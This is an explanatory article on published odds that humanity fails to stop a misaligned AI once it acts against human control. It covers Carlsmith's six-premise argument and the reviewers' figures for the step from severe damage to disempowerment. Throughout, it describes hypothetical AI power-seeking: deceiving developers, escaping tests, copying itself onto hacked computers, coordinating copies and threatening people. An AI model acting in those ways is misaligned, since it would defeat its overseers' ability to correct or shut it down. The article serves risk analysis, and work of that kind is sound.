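# Published odds that humanity fails to stop a misaligned AI once it acts against human control

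## What the numbers measure: the steps after a misaligned AI begins to act

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of the research concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not be conscious or hostile. Money and computing power help with almost any aim, so a capable system with the wrong aim may turn to power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from interference. Researchers and commentators usually give a single probability for the whole sequence of events leading to catastrophe, known in the field as "p(doom)". *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a visual explainer from EleutherAI, reports that such estimates for an AI takeover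 range from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. Far fewer writers have separately estimated the last stage, in which people must stop a misaligned AI that is already working against those in charge of it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises that lead from the building of capable, planning AI systems to the permanent loss of human control. The early premises, which take up most of the report, concern whether anyone builds these systems, whether people have strong reasons to use them, and whether misaligned ones end up in use. Carlsmith then supposes that a misaligned system is in use and has begun to seek power. "It is a further question, though, what happens then," he writes, and the later premises address that question.

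Evidence about the early links does not carry over to the later ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, described a similar chain, with the failure of human intervention as a separate stage, and argued that each step from one stage to the next needs its own support. For instance, a laboratory test in which a model lies to its examiners is evidence about an early link, but only weak evidence about whether banks, network operators and governments could shut down a system that had lied to them. Sienicki and Sienicki declined to assign a probability to any part of the chain.

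### The three later links

The first step after a misaligned AI begins to act is a failure of correction, Carlsmith's term for noticing that an AI is seeking power and preventing it from gaining or keeping that power. His easy example is a laboratory that spots a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and his hard one is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers around the world. Correction can fail because nobody notices, because people notice too late, or because they could stop the system only by doing something they refuse to do, such as switching off the internet. Correction is rarely a single event. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI failures of growing severity will occur and that people will contain many of them. The early ones may serve as warning shots, lesser incidents that reveal the danger while there is still time to act.

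In the next step, the AI's gains spread until nearly all humans permanently lose the ability to steer their future, an outcome called disempowerment. Failed correction does not guarantee this, since a misaligned system might keep some money and servers while people go on running everything else. Carlsmith considers such arrangements, in which humans share power with systems they could not remove, but he doubts that they would last. He also counts the gains of all misaligned systems together, so disempowerment does not require a single system to take over. He compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say over the planet even though no single person or institution rules it.

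The remaining step is a successful decisive strike, in which an AI takes control or kills everyone in a single attempt that leaves humans unable to respond.

Failed correction and spreading disempowerment can play out over years and involve many AI systems. A strike is one sudden act, and if it succeeds, people get no further chance to correct the AI. The three links are therefore partly alternative routes to the same end. Multiplying their probabilities would give the odds of only the unusual case in which people fail to correct the AI, then lose power everywhere, and then suffer a strike as well, so the result would be far too small. The routes do affect each other, though. People who take an early incident seriously may prevent a strike, and if a strike fails, people still have to correct the AI.

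Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, drew a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" catastrophes. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This looks like the slow version of the later links, but it is much broader because no AI has to be seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made that explicit in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, firms and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, and the firms that do so grow richer and use their wealth to influence the states that might have restrained them. Humans lose their influence even though no AI system ever acted against its overseers. That may be a serious danger, but a probability for it does not measure whether people can stop a misaligned AI that is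 already acting against them.

### Reading a conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Nearly every number for the later links is conditional, so leaving out the assumption changes the claim.

Take an invented forecaster. She thinks that an incident in which an AI acts against its overseers has a 50 per cent chance of becoming severe, and that a severe incident has a 40 per cent chance of becoming total, which is to say of ending in disempowerment. The product rule gives her odds from the first incident:

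P(total | incident) = P(severe | incident) × P(total | severe) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The vertical bar means "given". Out of 100 such incidents, 50 become severe, and 20 of those 50 become total. Her estimate of the chance that an incident becomes total is therefore 20 per cent, but a newspaper could accurately quote her as saying "40 per cent", which is the chance that a severe incident becomes total. Multiplying the two probabilities works because every total incident is also severe, even if it passes through the severe stage in an hour.

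The rule requires the 40 per cent to be a judgement about a world where severe damage has already happened, taking into account what that implies about how capable the AI is and how badly its overseers have done so far. The steps need not be independent of each other. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, illustrates this with four biased coins. Humanity flips them one at a time, survives if any lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. The bias of the fourth coin matters only in worlds where the first three have already come up tails. It is disputed whether people can judge such worlds well, or whether multiplying many steps leads them to totals that are too low.

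The probabilities of alternative routes are added. Suppose the same forecaster thinks that, after a first incident, there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI attempts a decisive strike, and that the strike would succeed 60 per cent of the time. That route contributes 12 percentage points. In the other 80 per cent of cases no strike comes, but she sees a 10 per cent chance that humans lose power gradually, which contributes another 8 points. If a failed strike ends the danger (a simplification), her total is again 20 per cent. If asked only how likely a strike is to succeed once attempted, she would say 60 per cent.

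### Where a figure starts

Published figures start from at least four different places.

The earliest starting point for these odds is that powerful misaligned systems exist. Cappelen and colleagues start there with the last of their four probabilities, which they call oversight. It is the chance that people can reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity, given that nothing kept AI from becoming extremely powerful and that its goals did not keep it from being dangerous.

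A second starting point is that people have deployed misaligned systems. Carlsmith comes close to this in a shortened version of his argument, which assumes only that such systems are much easier to build than safe ones and look attractive to deploy. His final estimate therefore covers both the deployment and all the damage that follows.

Carlsmith's main version starts much later, after a high-impact failure, meaning misaligned power-seeking that has caused more than $1 trillion of damage in total. That much damage, which he likens to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far less than the loss of everything.

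Other figures are conditional on AI systems attempting a takeover. Al-Sibai's news article *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, for example, opens with the quoted claim that if all AI systems were trying to kill us, "they would definitely kill us".

The table extends the invented forecaster's view backwards, with two more made-up numbers for the earlier steps.

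| What she assumes has already happened | Chance of the next step | Chance of disempowerment from here |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems exist | 80% that someone deploys one | 8% |
| Someone has deployed one | 50% that it acts against its overseers | 10% |
| A first incident has occurred | 50% that it becomes severe | 20% |
| The damage is severe | 40% that it becomes total | 40% |

All four figures in the last column express the same opinion, but they would look like a fivefold disagreement if they came from four different people. Conversely, two forecasters who both say "20 per cent" may disagree a great deal if one starts from deployment and the other from the first trillion dollars of damage. A reader can convert one figure into another only if the author has published the probabilities of the steps in between.

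An attempted takeover has no row in the table because it has no fixed place in the sequence. It could be the first incident anyone notices, or it could come after years of lesser damage. The odds that an attempt succeeds also depend on the kind of system making it. A weak AI's clumsy attempt that ends within an hour still counts, and including it lowers the odds. Carlsmith remarks that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail, so the attempts they do make should succeed more often. A figure for "an attempt" is hard to use unless its author specifies the kind of attempt and the kind of system.

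Some authors also put the steps in a different order. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) first gives a probability that transformative AI arrives, then a probability that it takes over, and then a probability that an AI that has taken over is misaligned. The takeover probability therefore includes takeovers by an AI whose goals suit humanity well. This makes it different from the probability that people fail to stop a misaligned AI, though headlines might call both the odds of an AI takeover.

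### Where a figure ends

Figures also differ in their end point. Extinction means that no humans are left. Disempowerment, as defined above, is broader. It includes every extinction caused by AI, as well as outcomes in which humans lose all influence but live on, perhaps comfortably. The probability of extinction therefore cannot exceed that of disempowerment when both are measured from the same starting point, and it may be much lower.

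Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Extinction caused by AI would normally count. Disempowerment would count only if the future under AI control were much worse than the one humans had lost. Carlsmith makes this a separate premise with its own probability, because someone could hold that the AI systems in charge would build a good world. The term also covers events that involve no AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki list irreversible civilisational collapse as a separate end point from extinction and permanent disempowerment, and note that the three can overlap.

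Authors differ on which outcomes count as failure. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of personal autonomy as humanity's failure to survive. In their definition, humanity survives if AI systems hold political control but people remain largely free in their private lives. Under the definition of disempowerment used here, that outcome would probably be a defeat if it were permanent.

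"Loss of control" is an even looser term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared official and academic definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement even on whether lost control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is final, whereas the International AI Safety Report refers to having no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues' own scale runs from mild deviations, through events that people can contain at great cost, to a worst category, which they illustrate with extinction. They left human disempowerment off the scale because they considered its place too uncertain.

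### Why one overall number is no help

A single p(doom) combines all of this. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, lists possible meanings of the phrase, including death from AI within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death soon after superintelligence arrives. Even if the time frame and end point were settled, the number would not determine the odds of the later steps. For example, two people could both put the overall risk at 10 per cent. One might see a 12.5 per cent chance that a misaligned AI ever acts against its overseers and an 80 per cent chance that humanity fails to stop it if one does. The other might put the first chance at 80 per cent and the second at 12.5. After the first real incident, the first person's estimate of the overall risk should rise to 80 per cent, and the second person's only to 12.5.

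Cappelen and colleagues give a less extreme example. One of their illustrative profiles, the "alignment fan", puts the overall risk at 21.6 per cent but believes that oversight fails 60 per cent of the time once powerful misaligned systems exist. The gap is wider in Al-Sibai's article, where the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano gives "a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead, beneath a headline quotation in which human defeat is certain once every AI system is trying to kill us. The two statements are compatible, since most of the doubt can be about whether AI systems would ever turn on people together. Neither gives the odds of stopping one misaligned system, or a few, while the rest still do what people want.

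## A reasoned estimate: Carlsmith's 40 per cent

Carlsmith's 2021 report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the later steps their own probability, which a single p(doom) figure does not show. He estimates a 40 per cent chance that misaligned power-seeking, once it has done more than $1 trillion of damage, goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity. He explains his reasoning in a full section on correction and gives the number later, in a list of probabilities for all six premises.

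### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over humans would do for them. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and all of them must hold by 2070. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

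| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
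| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 per cent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that escaped without anyone choosing to deploy it.

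The 65 per cent for a high-impact failure (premise 4) depends heavily on the earlier premises. If dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and the expected rewards are large, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use them and the rest to feel pressure to follow. He is also pessimistic about international coordination. But people may respond well to warning shots, the systems may be too limited to do so much harm, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a mistake of that size. For scale, he cites cost estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

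A good response to warning shots would keep the damage below $1 trillion, so the 65 per cent already includes a judgement about how often early correction fails. The 40 per cent for the spread to all of humanity applies only to worlds where that correction has failed.

### Why warning shots may not be enough

Carlsmith expects people to contain many early failures, partly because weak systems are easier to shut down. Weak systems are also worse at predicting when they will be caught, so they are more likely to misbehave where people are watching. Developers may also provoke misbehaviour deliberately in controlled settings. When a system lies to its developers or breaks out of a test environment, they learn something about how well their training methods work. The earlier this happens, the more time everyone has to act on it.

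Carlsmith thinks some people are too optimistic in expecting that incidents like these will prompt an adequate response if AI improves gradually. One reason is that recognising a problem does not solve it, and a bad fix can hide it. If developers penalise a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect.

The incidents may also stop without any improvement in the systems' aims, since more capable systems make fewer hopeless attempts. Developers could then conclude that their fixes had worked, or that the earlier incidents came from a lack of intelligence rather than from wrong aims. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the period of open misbehaviour could be short or never come, because understanding the benefits of power is closely related to understanding how to avoid getting caught.

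This matters for the 40 per cent estimate because failures that cause more than $1 trillion in damage should include a larger share of well-judged attempts than earlier incidents did. Success in correcting the earlier incidents would then be a poor guide to the odds of correcting a severe failure.

Carlsmith's remaining reason is that people may carry on despite a warning they fully understand. He finds it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious developers will know that existing systems would seek power in realistic circumstances, but that others will use those systems anyway for profit or competitive advantage. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse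 when he wrote.

Carlsmith concedes that harm from AI could be more immediate and direct than harm from climate change, and easier to trace to its source. These differences are large, since a firm whose system has just emptied thousands of bank accounts would find it much harder to deny responsibility than a firm that emits carbon dioxide. But the comparison still supports the one point he uses it to make, that decades of public knowledge can coexist with an inadequate response.

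### From an attempt to lasting power

An AI that tries to gain power may fail, and Carlsmith lists the factors that could decide whether it does. Most of them involve ordinary resources. Extra computing power would let a system run more copies of itself, but it would have to buy, rent, steal or manufacture that power, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Hacking would help only if the system could beat the defences of the time. Developing new technology can take laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, all of which are hard to hide. A system could control automated factories and power grids more easily than ones that depend on human workers. Where it needed people, it would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten them.

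Some factors favour the AI. Copies of one system may coordinate far better than human groups do, and a system might weaken the institutions that would otherwise organise a response. It could also gain a good deal of power peacefully, by selling goods and services. A capacity for destruction could serve as a threat even if the AI never used it.

Carlsmith warns against imagining such a system loose in the world of 2021, because defenders would probably have their own AI tools for detecting and containing it. Other misaligned systems might also compete with it, and a system that is better than humans at some tasks may still be unable to do many things that are physically possible. He does not count on rivalry between AI systems to protect people, though. If nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth, he thinks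 the human position would be tenuous even if no single system were in the lead.

The list makes it plausible that some attempts will fail and others will succeed. It gives no weights for the factors, so nobody could calculate 40 per cent from it.

### How societies correct themselves

A severe incident would probably lead people to do more than shut down one system. Carlsmith expects "corrective feedback loops", in which failures change the conditions under which people build and use AI. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. A frightening enough failure could even lead to a previously unthinkable worldwide ban on certain systems.

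Carlsmith points to several cases of people holding back from a technology. High-profile nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, though he suspects the reductions did more harm than good. In 1950, he would have predicted that nuclear weapons would spread further and be used more than they had been by 2021. People have avoided human cloning and some kinds of human genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons. He suggests chemical weapons as another possible case, since armies seem to have used them less in combat in the Second World War than in the First. He presents much of this history as his own impression and does not analyse the cases in detail.

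The examples show that people can give up technologies that offer money or military advantage, but none of those technologies resisted. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast near the start of the report, noting that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Governments that ban reactors only have to make humans comply, whereas governments that ban an AI system that has already copied itself also have to defeat the system. The precedents are therefore better evidence that governments would act than that their action would work.

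Feedback also takes time, and Carlsmith thinks a rapid rise in AI capabilities is one of the main ways feedback could fail. If AI systems increasingly automate their own development, society has less time to learn from each failure, and a lead of a few months over competitors becomes a much larger lead in power. *Summary existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an outline of a later, shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, contrasts a rise over hours or days with one over months or years.

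Slower progress would not remove the danger. Safe systems may cost more or do less than risky ones, a difference that researchers call an "alignment tax". Cautious developers would then be at a disadvantage, and so would anyone trying to use safe AI systems to stop dangerous ones. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for a long time after deployment and turn against people only when other failures had caused enough disorder in society. If one group of systems did $1 trillion of damage, that could create enough disorder for another group to act.

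Carlsmith concludes that an adequate response would probably have to address at least one underlying cause: the technical difficulty of making AI safe, the strong incentives to use it anyway, or the number of people in a position to take the risk. He writes that "it seems unsurprising if this proves difficult."

Humans might also end up sharing power with a system that had too many backup copies to remove, or that controlled weapons that would make a continued fight ruinous. Carlsmith does not analyse such arrangements in depth, but he doubts they would last, because a system with long-term goals that had already gained power against human wishes would still have the motive and the opportunity to gain more. Since the premise has a deadline of 2070, a truce would count as avoiding disempowerment even if it broke down in 2075.

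### What supports the number

Carlsmith gives only three sentences of explanation in the paragraph where he sets the 40 per cent, compared with three paragraphs for the 65 per cent he assigns to a high-impact failure. He says that $1 trillion of damage is very different from the complete disempowerment of humanity, so the first need not lead to the second, especially if AI improves slowly. He also says that a world with this much damage would be in a dire position. He thinks people might respond properly at that point, but that this is far from certain.

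The earlier section on correction supports these sentences only in a general way. It gives reasons why correction could succeed or fail, but no historical failure rate and no model for turning those reasons into a probability, so a reader could accept all its arguments and still choose 20 or 70 per cent.

The figure also averages over very different situations. The $1 trillion in damage could come from thousands of frauds over many years or from one system that seized critical infrastructure in a week. The second case looks far more likely to end in disempowerment. The speed of AI progress matters too. As an invented example, suppose the chance of disempowerment were 70 per cent in worlds where AI capabilities rise quickly and 20 per cent where they rise slowly. If 40 per cent of the worlds with severe damage were fast ones, the average would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40 per cent. Carlsmith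 publishes no such breakdown, but someone sure that progress will be slow should probably give a figure below his 40 per cent.

To get the odds from an earlier starting point, one multiplies the two figures:

P(disempowerment | premises 1–3) = 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26

Out of 100 worlds in which the first three premises hold, 35 have no high-impact failure by 2070, 39 have one but avoid disempowerment by then, and 26 end in disempowerment. The 26 per cent is roughly the chance of losing control for good once misaligned systems are in use. It is not exact because in all 100 worlds such systems are easy to build and tempting to deploy, but they may not be deployed in every one. If someone deployed them in only 90 of the 100 worlds (another invented number), the chance given deployment would be 26 out of 90, or 29 per cent.

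The 2070 deadline also affects these figures. Some of the 39 worlds may have recovered for good, while in others the outcome may still be undecided by then. Carlsmith says later dates would raise his numbers.

### The same estimate in three premises

In an appendix, Carlsmith checks his estimate by compressing the argument into three premises. He gives a 65 per cent chance that capable systems are built, 35 per cent that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones but still attractive to deploy, and 20 per cent that deployed systems then disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 per cent, which he again rounds to about 5.

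The 20 per cent covers the same ground as the last three of the six premises, whose probabilities multiply to 24.7 per cent (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). The short version therefore looks more optimistic, partly because the 24.7 per cent applies only to worlds with strong incentives to build these systems. The 20 per cent also covers worlds without those incentives, where there is presumably less pressure to take risks.

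This accounts for less than half of the gap. In the long version, strong incentives and the safety problem occur together in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32 per cent of the worlds where capable systems can be built. The short version has the safety problem in 35 per cent of those worlds, so strong incentives are present in about 91 per cent of them (32 out of 35). Even if no catastrophe happened without strong incentives, the last step should then be 0.91 × 24.7, or about 22.6 per cent. The remaining difference of two or three points is small enough to be rounding, and Carlsmith says that small differences are "in the noise".

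He also rewrites the six premises in positive terms, giving a 60 per cent chance that the power-seeking does not disempower nearly all humans. The numbers match his original estimates because he tried to keep the two sets consistent. He doubts that the exercise removes much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### Caveats and later statements

Carlsmith asks readers to hold all of these numbers very lightly, and says his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He reports these ranges only for the total, so they do not show how much his 40 per cent for the fifth premise would vary.

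Two of his doubts concern the argument as a whole. It describes a very specific future, and he has a sense that such visions are usually wrong. He also says that he and the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, though he describes the adjustment as hazy. He also mentions the multiple-stage fallacy, the objection that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can bias the result.

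In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10. He gave no new figures for the premises, so we can't tell which ones he had revised. If he had changed only the fifth, he would have had to raise it from 40 to about 78 per cent to reach 10 per cent overall. But he could also have reached just under 11 per cent by raising the first premise to 90 per cent and the third to 60, leaving the fifth at 40.

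A version less than half as long followed in March 2023. Carlsmith announced it in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023) and quoted its conclusion, where he writes that it is "plausible" that efforts to contain and correct the problem will fail. There he again puts the overall risk above 10 per cent, this time as the chance that he lives to see humanity disempowered, but does not give aробability for each premise. Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, the volume meant to include the shorter version, in September 2025.

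In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith says that some of his earlier work was too vague about why an AI would choose to seek power. That choice depends partly on the AI's chance of success and on how good its alternatives are. Better defences should therefore lower both of his later figures, by discouraging some attempts and defeating others.

In the same essay he argues that people may well be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all opponents together. But his optimism depends on help from other powerful AI systems, which could join forces against humans or each stop following instructions. He therefore thinks it will be much harder to avoid a world in which people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it, or because active efforts to restrain them succeed. He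 gives no percentage for either judgement.

Carlsmith now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its AI model, Claude, according to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*. He announced the move in November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he put a "double-digit" probability on the technology that such companies are building destroying the entire future of the human species. That estimate covers the whole chain and has no deadline, and it does not update the 40 per cent. He also said that he planned to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, and acknowledged the conflict of interest. A financial stake in an AI company could push his estimates down, whereas the influence he had worried about in 2021, from colleagues selected for their concern about AI, would tend to push them up.

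## Twelve reviewers on the same step, and the dispute over multiplying steps

Other people have also estimated the probability of the step from severe damage to disempowerment. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of Carlsmith's draft to give their own probability for each of the six premises. Carlsmith collected twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with a summary of everyone's figures and some of his replies. He added two of them later, in October 2022 and July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

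### The spread of the figures

The table gives each reviewer's probability for a high-impact failure (premise 4) and for disempowerment after such a failure (premise 5). The "both steps" column multiplies the two to give the chance that misaligned AI disempowers humanity in a world where capable systems can be built, people want them, and safe ones are much harder to make. The last column is each reviewer's overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070.

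| Reviewer | High-impact failure | Disempowerment, given that failure | Both steps | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | not separated | not separated | 95% | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
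| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | above 80% | far below 1% | below 1% | below 0.001% |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Carlsmith's shorter three-premise version, so his 95 per cent also covers the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the same combined step at 20 per cent.

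Among the eleven reviewers who separated the steps, the median for disempowerment is 50 per cent, ten points above Carlsmith's estimate, and the median for a high-impact failure is 65 per cent, the same as his. Multiplying the two medians gives 32.5 per cent, but the median of the eleven products is 20 per cent, because several people who were pessimistic about one step were optimistic about the other. Neither figure describes a typical opinion, because four of the twelve reviewers put the combined probability of the two steps above 70 per cent, six put it at 20 per cent or below, and only Nanda and Levinstein fell in between.

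The reviewers' figures are not independent of Carlsmith's, since they had all read his report. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, adopted three of Carlsmith's probabilities, including the 65 per cent for a high-impact failure. That 65 per cent is also the middle figure of the eleven, so the median matches Carlsmith's number partly because Aschenbrenner adopted it. On the questionnaire, reviewers had to give only "a loose sense" of where they stood on a claim.

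Each reviewer was also imagining a different situation. Thorstad's first four probabilities multiply to 0.0045 per cent, so his 0.5 per cent for disempowerment applies to a situation he gave about a 1 in 22,000 chance of arising. Kokotajlo's multiply to 47 per cent, so his estimate applies to a situation he thought almost as likely as not.

The reviewers' estimates of total risk are a poor guide to their estimates for this step. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the total risk at 2 per cent, but if the first three premises hold, Wallace puts humanity's chance of losing at 71 per cent and the engineer puts it at 9 per cent. Wallace's total is low mainly because he sees only a 10 per cent chance that the relevant systems become possible by 2070.

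### Where the optimism sits

The engineer gave a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI does $1 trillion of damage and a 90 per cent chance that such damage would end in disempowerment. The engineer expected warning shots and feedback loops to prevent severe failures, so quoting only the second figure would wrongly suggest that this was one of the most alarmed reviewers. The engineer also objected to Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, arguing that far more people can emit carbon dioxide than will ever be able to build such systems.

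Aschenbrenner was more optimistic about the other step, disempowerment. He thought damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, partly because a committed terrorist group could already do a great deal of harm without powerful AI, and he kept Carlsmith's 65 per cent for that step. But he expected people to stop the AI after that, so he halved Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment to 20 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives 13 per cent for Aschenbrenner and 9 per cent for the engineer, although their estimates for disempowerment differ by 70 points.

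A reviewer can coherently give a low probability to one step and a high probability to the next. If people nearly always catch misbehaving systems early, the rare system that causes $1 trillion of damage has beaten defences that usually work, so there is less reason to trust those defences afterwards.

In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel said he found it hard to judge the two premises separately. He did not know what $1 trillion of damage should look like. It could be wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, or merely a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more frightening than others to someone worried about losing control for good. He would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly, without first estimating the damage.

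Merging the two steps seems right for comparing reviewers, because the product depends less than either figure alone on where a reviewer draws the line between them. But after a real disaster, people would want the probability of what happens next, which they couldn't get from the merged figure alone.

### Competition as a check

Aschenbrenner's main reason for optimism is that a misaligned AI would emerge among many other AI systems, including specialised ones for cyber defence. In his view, badly behaved people, firms and states already restrain one another, and competition keeps powerful agents such as China and Amazon in check. He thinks it would be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another, and he finds it implausible that many systems of different kinds would all fail in the same way at once.

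He also argues that whoever has the most computing power will be strongest, and that chips and data centres are physical things that a navy can intercept and missiles can destroy. He says an AI would need at least a large fraction of the world's computing power to take over, and asks why anyone would let it have that much.

Aschenbrenner describes two scenarios that would defeat this reasoning. In the first, someone suddenly builds a far superior system in a world otherwise like today's, and he thinks humanity would then be doomed. In the second, many systems behave well deceptively for years, until people have put them in charge of every large military. He considers this unlikely because all of them would have to keep up the pretence through testing and deployment, and any one might give the others away.

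Carlsmith replied in the same document with an example of why he does not count on rivalry among AI systems to protect people. In his example, several very powerful systems each try to maximise clicks on a different website, and each is strong enough to hold the others back. If humans can no longer compete with any of these systems, humans still lose power.

On this view, the outcome depends on whether people stay competitive, which they could do with safe AI as capable as the dangerous kind. Without it, they would have to rely on specialised tools, good cybersecurity, control of chips, or unsafe systems that they had somehow induced to do useful work. Carlsmith regards such advantages as temporary at best, because the most advanced systems would keep getting more capable.

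He sees an obvious way for many systems to fail together. If nobody has worked out how to make them safe, everyone who builds one builds an unsafe one. An unsafe system sent to fight another also needs autonomy and resources to win, so its owners would be giving power to something they could not trust. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, but running it takes much less, so a finished system could be a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips. It might buy or hack into more, or operate under the protection of a company or government that others hesitate to attack.

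Carlsmith is right that a balance of power protects only those who still have some power. The people in the courts, customer base and competing firms that constrain Amazon are about as clever as its managers, so its example tells us little about a contest with something much cleverer. But this doesn't settle the odds, because people might still hold most of the useful AI and nearly all of the weapons when the contest takes place. Carlsmith finds some comfort in slower scenarios, where he expects people and moderately powerful misaligned systems to bargain and trade instead of facing each other as two blocs.

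Levinstein also wanted the report to say more about the balance between aligned and misaligned systems. He suggested that humans might have advantages other than intelligence, but might also hand power to AI voluntarily. His 50 per cent for disempowerment is consistent with these considerations roughly offsetting each other.

Aschenbrenner's 20 per cent is hard to compare with Carlsmith's 40 because the two figures cover different outcomes. Aschenbrenner says he mostly counted disempowerment that would be catastrophic, leaving out mild cases such as an AI that takes charge and pursues economic growth with too little regard for opera. He reasons that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible aims, so the AIs that end up in control will tend to have aims that are only slightly wrong. Including the mild cases would raise his figure for disempowerment and lower the 50 per cent he gave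 to the next premise, that disempowerment is a catastrophe.

### What a disaster would teach

Soares gave 95 per cent because he doubts that people will get a useful warning, or that they would use one. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that few systems will be able to do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Soares expects sharp jumps in what thinking can achieve as its quality improves. A million hours of work by six-year-olds may not help with a problem that fourteen-year-olds would solve in the same number of hours, and AI developers could cross the equivalent gap in a weekend.

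Carlsmith was not sure that technology behaves like this. Early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet and took time to reach 1,600 miles, and a word processor with some features missing is still useful. But he took the point seriously, and wrote that he had been thinking about revising his probability for premise 5 so that worlds with $1 trillion of damage and worlds with full disempowerment overlap more. That would mean raising it from 40 per cent. He published no new figure for the premise when he later doubled his overall estimate, so this remark is the best evidence of which way he was leaning.

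Soares's example of a wasted warning is Covid-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that it would not bring a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If civilisation can't stop work with doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics behind it, he sees little reason to expect it to restrain an industry with huge profits at stake.

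Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but thought the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island suggested the opposite. He described an AI that crashes the financial system, kills 50 million people with a biological weapon, and is stopped only when governments turn off the internet and destroy large numbers of computers. He thought this could lead to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's data centres. Soares accepted that such an event might change people's minds, but did not expect it to happen, because an AI capable of that much would probably be capable of more.

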